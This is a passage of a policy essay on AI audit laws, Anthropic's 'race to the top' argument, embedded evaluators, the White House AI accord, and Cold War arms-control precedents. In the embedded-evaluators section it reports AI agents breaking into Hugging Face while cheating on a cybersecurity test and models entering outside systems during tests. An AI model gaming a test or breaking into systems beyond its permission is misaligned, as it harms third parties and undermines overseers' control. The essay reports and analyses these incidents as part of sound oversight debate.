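Earlier drafts went further. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes one that might have protected developers of certified models from liability. Companies would then have had a strong reason to get certified, but an equally strong reason to look for a certificate that was easy to get. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) describes a later draft with a state commission on AI standards and safety, and names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill. Another draft covered audits against an "advanced safety standard", according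 to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. None of these features is in the final law.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. From 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls that a company needs to comply with California law on AI, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must describe their methods, keep records for ten years and protect employees who report misconduct. They can't audit their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had an important role in the audited work at the client during the previous year. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of these duties by following their profession's rules.

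Auditors don't have to pass a test of skill to register. The auditor has to give its report to the company, but AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. Legislators also weakened the rule against auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier draft barred an auditor from working for a client until 12 months after the audit, while the final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

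The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Its representative warned that a register without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", Citizen Portal reported. This is a reasonable objection to registration alone. The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026) supported both bills as complementary, and SB 813 could complement the register by identifying the more capable auditors on it. But neither bill creates demand for their services. California's frontier law doesn't require an audit, so for now demand will have to come mainly from Illinois, where audits become compulsory in 2028, and from companies that have promised to admit outside evaluators.

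Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that California's laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". California's agency could use that year to write a demanding entrance test for auditors under SB 813, such as finding hidden flaws in a model. The agency would need a new law to assign auditors to companies at random, because no company currently has to accept an auditor.

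## AI companies competing on safety

Until audits become compulsory, AI companies decide how much outside checking to accept. Anthropic has long argued that competition can push them to accept more. Its own record contains evidence for and against this claim.

### How a careful company could pull up its rivals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls competition on safety a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes it as showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. A company first has to build models good enough for rivals to take it seriously. It then publishes its safety methods, which others can copy, and attracts staff and customers who care about safety. Rivals adopt the same practices to compete for those people. Regulators can add to the pressure, because it is easier to require what a successful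 company already does.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. He asks people who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no names or dates, so outsiders can't check the claim. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that some applicants praise a practice only because they want Anthropic to hire them.

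In early 2026, Anthropic lost a large customer but gained consumers by restricting how its models could be used. It refused to let the US Defense Department use them for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Over the next few days, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

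The argument about regulators has better support, since state laws now require the safety frameworks that Anthropic and others were already publishing.

Amodei admits that a company at the front of the field has more influence on its rivals but also makes everyone move faster. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off if, as he believes, even Anthropic's standards are far too low, because rivals then copy both the speed and the inadequate precautions.

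### Seventeen months of safety frameworks

Anthropic often cites the spread of safety frameworks as evidence for the race to the top. It published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* confirms that other leading companies followed with their own versions. The dates suggest that governments also contributed substantially to the spread of these frameworks.

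| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its framework |
| October 2023 | At Britain's request, leading developers describe their safety policies before the Bletchley summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
| 21 May 2024 | In Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks before the next summit |
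| 3 February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework |
| 8–10 February 2025 | Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish theirs, xAI's as a draft |
| 10 February 2025 | The Paris summit opens |

Four large companies published their frameworks within about a week of the Paris deadline. Meta published 17 months after Anthropic but less than nine months after promising in Seoul to do so. For these companies, the promise to governments is a better explanation than rivalry alone, which would probably have led them to publish at scattered times, as each began to lose staff or customers.

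OpenAI and Google are harder to classify. Both published their frameworks before there was a formal deadline, which fits Anthropic's account. But OpenAI said in October 2023, just before Bletchley, that it was already writing such a policy, and Google released its framework four days before the Seoul meeting. *Two Anthropics* suggests that large companies facing similar regulatory pressure may have developed similar frameworks in parallel.

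The Seoul commitments asked companies to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain what they would do on reaching them. This was already the core of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic probably deserves credit for the template. Governments then added a deadline, but several signatories, including the French company Mistral, missed it without any obvious penalty.

Publishing a safety framework is also easier than keeping it strict. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if the overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and that it would announce the change. Under this clause, a careless rival could still lead a more careful company to lower its standards.

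### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In 2023, Anthropic promised to delay developing models that might be dangerous until it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it made that promise conditional. Under the new policy, quoted by Axios, it would delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) called this one of the industry's most dramatic policy shifts.

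Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that governments had been slow to act and that no single company could provide some of the safeguards later models would need. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quoted a spokesperson as saying the company had always expected to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy".

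Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* also requires the company to publish reports on the risks of its models, with some redactions, and the company aims to have independent outsiders review them. The public may learn more from these reports than from the old pledge, but the reports don't stop a dangerous model.

Anthropic had loosened an earlier commitment too. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete found that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

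Anthropic's reasoning in 2026 matches the two-state game, in which the only careful player gives up the lead *g*. The new pledge is strongest when Anthropic is far ahead and disappears when rivals are close, which is when teams cut their precautions in Armstrong's model. Admitting this openly has some merit, since a promise the company expected to break would give false reassurance. But if recruits and customers rewarded restraint as strongly as Amodei believes, Anthropic would have had less need for the exception.

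Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies had brought the problem on themselves. He said they had spent years resisting broad regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei cites banks as a precedent, since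 some have government supervisors working in their offices.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The race-to-the-top argument predicts this response. The companies then had to decide how much evaluators could see and publish, and Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication.

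On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo Research, another evaluator, at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
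|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only some employees approved in advance for substantive discussions |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

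METR's terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo's come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from its other statements, collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

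The other three organisations at OpenAI have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

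Safety researchers quickly objected that OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

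Anthropic's programme has weaknesses too. Only METR has employee-like access so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, a large consultancy, directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

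Team size is another problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a frontier developer, because reading the internal documents would take up most of their time. Evaluators who find a danger also need the company to act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

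Competition seems to have improved outside scrutiny at both companies, since neither had admitted a team on these terms before. But OpenAI copied the promise within hours and then took two months to deliver a weaker version. Other pressures were growing. California sued OpenAI that November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

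### The White House accord

By then, OpenAI had also made a promise to the American government. On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
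2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator carries out its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord imposes no legal requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards. According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

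The accord's main advantage over rivalry is its reach. Meta and xAI, which had been slow to publish frameworks, made the same promise as Anthropic on the same day. But each company still picks its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, and a company that hires a lenient one faces no stated penalty. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. The question is a good one, even though her company sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules about who may do the work.

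A common standard can also give a company an excuse to do less. When OpenAI announced its evaluators, it cited the accord but, as Mowshowitz points out, not Altman's more demanding pledge. California's milder law had a similar effect on New York's.

### Chinese developers

Neither the accord nor American rivalry puts much direct pressure on developers in China. One count of 857 Chinese releases found safety reports for only about 31 (3.6%). Tencent and others have since published more, so the figure probably understates what Chinese companies disclose now.

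Chinese companies may test their models more than their few published reports suggest. Chinese rules require providers to assess public chatbots before launch, and companies can give the results to officials without publishing them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies also signed safety commitments through an industry association, including promises to test their models and be more open about them. These commitments were voluntary, like those made in Seoul.

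The race-to-the-top mechanism is weak in China. Anthropic doesn't sell its models there and competes with Chinese developers for relatively few recruits, so a Chinese company loses little by ignoring its example. The pressure could be stronger abroad, where many businesses use Chinese open-weight models. A bank in Singapore or São Paulo could refuse to install a model that lacks a safety report, and the developer would lose a customer it wants.

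### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies from A to F, which makes it easier for buyers to compare them. For the December 2025 edition, its researchers collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

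| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− |

Four companies improved between the editions and none got worse, but this is weak evidence of a slow race to the top. The institute also changed its indicators and its panel, and some grades depend on what companies publish, so a higher grade may reflect better documents more than safer models. The three leading companies stayed well ahead of the others. No company got above a D in either edition for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

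The institute isn't a neutral observer, because it organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. This may affect what it counts as a good score, though it doesn't make its evidence wrong. The December edition also came out before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

### What crash tests did for cars

Car buyers have had better information than this for decades. The US government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, began rating cars in a frontal test in 1995. IIHS usually buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't prepare one specially for the test.

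The ratings reflect how drivers fare in real crashes. IIHS found that drivers of cars with its top rating in that frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. For its side-impact test, the equivalent figure was 70%. These comparisons don't show how many of the safer designs exist because of the ratings, but manufacturers clearly respond to being rated.

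In 2012, IIHS introduced a harder test, in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. Of the first 11 cars it tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, only three got one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers then strengthened their cars, but some strengthened mainly the side that IIHS tested. In 2016, IIHS repeated the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn the top rating on the passenger side too. IIHS began rating the passenger side the next year.

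The European ratings include a case closer to AI. From 1997, Euro NCAP, a testing programme backed by governments and consumer groups, gave cars separate scores for how well they protected their occupants and the pedestrians they hit. Occupant scores rose quickly, while pedestrian scores stayed poor for years. Buyers paid more readily for their own safety than for a stranger's. The EU passed a law on pedestrian protection in 2003, and Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of a car's overall score in 2009.

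Ratings don't remove the worst cars from the market either. Latin NCAP, the equivalent programme for Latin America, gave the Nissan Tsuru zero stars in 2013. The car was cheap and popular in Mexico, and Nissan kept making it until 2017, when the country was tightening its safety rules.

AI ratings could borrow the practice of testing products as customers receive them and making the test harder once most pass. They would probably work best for faults that hurt the customer, such as an agent that deletes a company's files. They would do less to prevent AI from helping with a biological attack, because the victims would mostly be outsiders, like pedestrians hit by a car.

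### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear companies had a stronger reason to worry about accidents at other companies' plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, they realised that one company's accident could close the whole industry. That December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

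INPO sends a team, including staff from other operators, to each plant about every two years. The team watches people work for about two weeks, and INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. A poor grade also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. In 2010, INPO's president said that the typical plant had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. The regulator had also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO can't take credit for all of that improvement.

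INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to replace senior managers, and the chief executive left in 1988. Joseph Rees, who studied the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that INPO's influence depended on having a powerful regulator behind it.

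Two layers of inspection can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Inspectors from both the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the government had missed the damage.

Amodei seems to want AI companies to think like nuclear operators, since he urges each company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. But nuclear operators mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could show one another their methods without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and an OpenAI engineer visiting Anthropic could learn secrets worth billions. Independent evaluators such as METR avoid part of this problem. AI companies also lack a joint insurer that charges careless members more, and no American regulator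 can shut down a frontier developer the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant.

### Why Anthropic wants a law

Critics of the race to the top argue that it can improve average practice but can't guarantee a minimum. In an invented example, five careful companies each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, a sixth, careless company has a 10% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 18.6%. If rivalry leads the five careful companies to halve their risk, the total falls to 14.4%. If a law instead brings only the sixth company down to 2%, it falls to 11.4%. The careless company is also the least likely to respond to pressure from recruits and safety-conscious customers.

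Anthropic doesn't claim that rivalry is enough. Amodei warned in his November essay that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported. He proposed a federal law with five parts, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises:

- Companies would have to assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally.
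- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside companies.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- They would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

He wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they have complied.

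Anthropic has a commercial interest in the proposed law, since it already does some of what the law would require and its rivals would have to catch up. It has also sometimes sought weaker terms, as it did with the Illinois audit. Mowshowitz supports most of the proposals but doubts that a legal duty to write risk reports would constrain a company determined to evade it. Others want much stricter rules, including Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

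Anthropic's waiting period suggests how far a company will go without a law. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is costly for a company that had just sold shares to the public. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for everyone, and no rival has to wait.

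## Arms rivalries that turned towards cooperation

A company or country that slows down alone risks losing its lead. The nuclear powers faced the same problem during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, yet they sometimes moved part of their rivalry into disarmament talks, civilian nuclear power, polar science or space flight.

Rivals redirect a contest when they move money, talent or ambition from the old aim to a new one. They may instead cooperate on one subject while building weapons as fast as before, which can be useful but leaves the original contest unchanged. Histories of the Cold War contain much more of this parallel cooperation than of redirection.

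### The "peace race" of 1961

In his *Address to the UN General Assembly* on 25 September, President Kennedy (1961) challenged the Soviet Union "not to an arms race, but to a peace race". Under his plan, the two countries would disarm in stages, and an international organisation would inspect them more closely as their weapons disappeared. In the end, countries would keep only the forces they needed for internal order and for a United Nations peace force. He wanted to begin with a ban on nuclear tests.

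The speech came at a bad time. East Germany had just built the Berlin Wall, and on 1 September the Soviet Union had broken a nuclear testing pause of almost three years. Kennedy admitted in the same speech that the United States was building up its own forces over Berlin. Five weeks after the speech, the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

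In the peace race, a generous proposal could win other governments' admiration whether or not it led to an agreement. Each side therefore had a reason to make offers that sounded good and to blame the other when talks failed. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, found that the desire to win over public opinion had already caused problems in the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1961. He advises governments not to negotiate in public.

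Kennedy's challenge did come with a new institution, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Congress created on 26 September. Its director advised the president, and in the summer of 1962 its staff drafted a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Soviet Union rejected the draft at once. But when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain returned to the idea in July 1963, they had a text to work from and needed only ten days to agree.

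Goodby argues in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that without ACDA the decisive steps would probably have slipped to a second Kennedy term. Older departments had other priorities. The secretary of state preferred an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons, and the military chiefs individually judged the limited test ban to be against the national interest. Goodby worked for ACDA and may overstate its role, but he gives similar credit to persistent pressure from Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan. ACDA became part of the State Department in 1999.

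### Osgood's arms race in reverse

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought that rivals could reduce tension before they were ready to sign anything. Every move in the Cold War produced a matching reaction, he argued in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), and each reaction confirmed the other side's worst fears. He hoped that friendly moves would produce matching reactions too. He called his method graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, describes how it works:

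1. One side publicly announces a new, more peaceful policy.
2. It takes a step by itself that is large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security.
3. It invites the rival to respond with a step of the rival's choosing, because a specific demand would probably look excessive.
4. If the rival responds, it takes a somewhat larger step. If not, it continues with small ones so that the rival can't dismiss the change as a trick.
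5. If the rival does something hostile, it responds firmly enough to avoid looking weak but leaves room to resume.

The two-state game shows why small steps matter. Without a reward, and with c = 2, g = 3 and h = 2, a state's payoff would fall from −4 to −7 if it became strong while its rival stayed weak. A state that goes only a tenth of the way loses 0.3 if the rival does nothing and gains 0.2 if the rival matches the step. A single step is therefore worth taking only if the chance of a match exceeds 60%. But if a matched first step always led to nine more, the total gain would be 2, and the first step would be worth taking if the chance of a match exceeded about 13%.

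The rival still gains more from a step it doesn't match (0.5) than from one it does (0.2), so it has little reason to match a step it expects to be the last. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, cites a related objection by the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler. A rival that behaves well over small matters may still cheat when the stakes are higher, and GRIT can't ensure that it won't.

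### How well 1963 fits the theory

Supporters of GRIT usually cite Kennedy's speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. Kennedy described a cycle in which suspicion bred suspicion and new weapons led to counter-weapons. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet government stopped jamming American radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, and its main newspapers printed the full text.

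On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up an emergency hotline. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted for the first time a test ban that still allowed underground tests, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. In the following months, both superpowers announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and small troop withdrawals from central Europe. They consulted informally about these steps but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them.

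In "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the events of 1963 as a partial test of the theory and thought they supported it. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) adds that Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson, which would strengthen the case for reciprocation.

But the order of events weakens Etzioni's case. Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed in April to send envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev accepted on 8 May, a month before the speech. The speech therefore didn't cause the talks. It may have changed their result, since Khrushchev had refused to consider a limited ban until late that spring, but he had other reasons to agree. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the superpowers close to war, and his quarrel with China was getting worse. Burr and Montford report that the American envoy thought Khrushchev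 wanted to use the treaty to isolate China, which was determined to test its own bomb.

It isn't clear that Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center article describes him as familiar with Osgood's book, but the evidence Bidgood found is thinner. A guide to Kennedy's papers lists copies of the book, including one that somebody in Michigan had sent him. Osgood also recommended a measured response to hostile moves, but Kennedy didn't respond to one incident that June. When American sensors detected what might have been a Soviet nuclear test in the atmosphere, a senior adviser suggested a public statement, but Kennedy took Macmillan's advice to stay silent.

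Kennedy's first step also required little sacrifice. According to Goodby, the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed America's bombs, had already conditionally endorsed a pause in atmospheric tests for 1963. This fit Osgood's method, which called for a safe first step. But neither side went on to give up anything it badly wanted, so the events of 1963 don't settle Wheeler's objection.

The treaty did a great deal for public health. Fallout from earlier tests may have killed more than 11,000 people in the United States alone, according to a government study that Burr and Montford cite. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. In Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev sees possible end to cold war*, Khrushchev warns that it "does not mean an end of the arms race". Both superpowers conducted about two thirds of their nuclear tests after signing it, nearly all of them underground. The Soviet arsenal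 grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

### The withdrawals of 1991

The closest large-scale match to GRIT came as the Soviet Union was collapsing. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range arms meant for use on a battlefield or at sea. He also took strategic bombers off alert. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes how crews at 11 air bases had moved their aircraft out of the alert areas by the end of the next day. For the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert.

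Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days after Bush did. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin, by then leading an independent Russia, responded in kind within a day of a second American announcement. NTI estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service. The whole American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to Koch (2018), a later paper also called *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*.

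Bush acted first, in public, and invited a response without making most of his steps depend on one, as Osgood had recommended. But these steps were not small or gradual, and Moscow learned of them only hours in advance. Both governments had also begun to worry about who would control the thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across the Soviet Union as it broke up, and the political conflict behind the arms race was already ending. The withdrawals therefore show that unilateral steps can be much faster than a treaty once rivals share a goal, but they don't show that such steps can create a shared goal.

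The two countries moved quickly by giving up verification. Neither had a legal duty to keep its promises or a right to check on the other. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* reports that the United States kept some warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage until it decided to retire them in a 2010 review. New Paradigms Forum's *Countervailing Posture, the “Offensive Nuclear Umbrella,” and the Future of Arms Control* accuses Russia of refusing to comply with its commitments. Without inspections, outsiders can't determine how far either country fell short.

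The exchange created no permanent body to oversee it, but Congress soon funded a programme to help the former Soviet republics secure and dismantle weapons. The Nuclear Security Summits later took up the related problem of keeping material away from terrorists. Formal limits on strategic weapons have since dwindled. CISAC's *Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet* describes New START, a 2010 treaty that was due to expire in February 2026, as the last such treaty left between the United States and Russia.

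### Atoms for Peace

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium to an international agency. The agency would use it for electricity, medicine and farming, and the material would no longer be available for bombs. Two days later he wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position, a calculation Soviet leaders could also make.

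The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957, but the superpowers never gave it enough uranium to affect their arsenals. Its work became advising on civilian nuclear power and inspecting it. Atoms for Peace led the United States and the Soviet Union to compete for prestige by offering reactors and training to other countries, but both continued to build bombs. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

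Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites the nuclear record to warn about an uncontrolled AI race. The world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and only 436 working reactors. Comparing these counts is a little unfair because a single reactor can power a large city, but he is right that the military use came first and attracted enormous effort.

Civilian help also spread the means to make weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor under a 1956 agreement, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. Both accepted India's promise to use their help for peaceful purposes and did not require international inspections. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in the nuclear device that it tested on 18 May 1974. The Indian government called this a peaceful explosion. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group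 to agree on stricter conditions for sales.

Researchers disagree about how typical India was. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving help with civilian nuclear technology were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes have rarely gone on to build bombs, partly because the programmes attract scrutiny and expose a country to costly sanctions. Both could be right, since help makes a bomb easier to build while inspections make the attempt riskier. In that case, the main mistake was exporting the technology before inspections existed.

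The IAEA became much more important after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which required members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections. McDonnell traces the treaty to a bargain that the superpowers worked out between 1964 and 1966. The Soviet Union feared that a planned NATO nuclear force would give West Germany access to the bomb. The United States dropped the plan, and the Soviet Union tolerated the existing arrangements for American weapons in Europe. The bargain let both superpowers keep other countries out of the contest without giving either an advantage or requiring them to reduce their own arsenals.

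### Research stations in Antarctica

Antarctica is a better example of redirection. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952, Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to do so later.

During the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month research programme that began in July 1957, scientists from 67 countries studied the Earth and its atmosphere together. Twelve countries ran stations in Antarctica, including an American one at the South Pole and a Soviet one deep in the interior near the southern geomagnetic pole. Governments still tried to impress one another, but with difficult expeditions and data that everyone could use.

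The 12 countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959 to keep this arrangement going. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions, suspends the dispute over territory without requiring anyone to give up a claim, and lets members inspect one another's stations at any time. A country that joins later can vote on how to manage the continent only while it carries out substantial research there. Some countries have met this requirement only superficially, by putting stations close together on an island that is easy to reach and repeating one another's work.

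The Soviet Union accepted the inspection rule in Antarctica while refusing to let inspectors roam its own territory. In his memoirs, quoted by Burr and Montford, Khrushchev explained that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Inspectors in Antarctica would not expose that weakness, since they would find only weather instruments. The superpowers could agree there because the continent had little military value, and the agreement had no visible effect on their arsenals.

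The same scientific year also intensified the rivalry elsewhere. Both superpowers had promised to launch satellites as part of it, and the Soviet Union launched first, with Sputnik in October 1957. Americans saw that a rocket able to launch a satellite could also carry a bomb across an ocean, and their government spent heavily on missiles and space flight.

### From the moon race to Apollo–Soyuz

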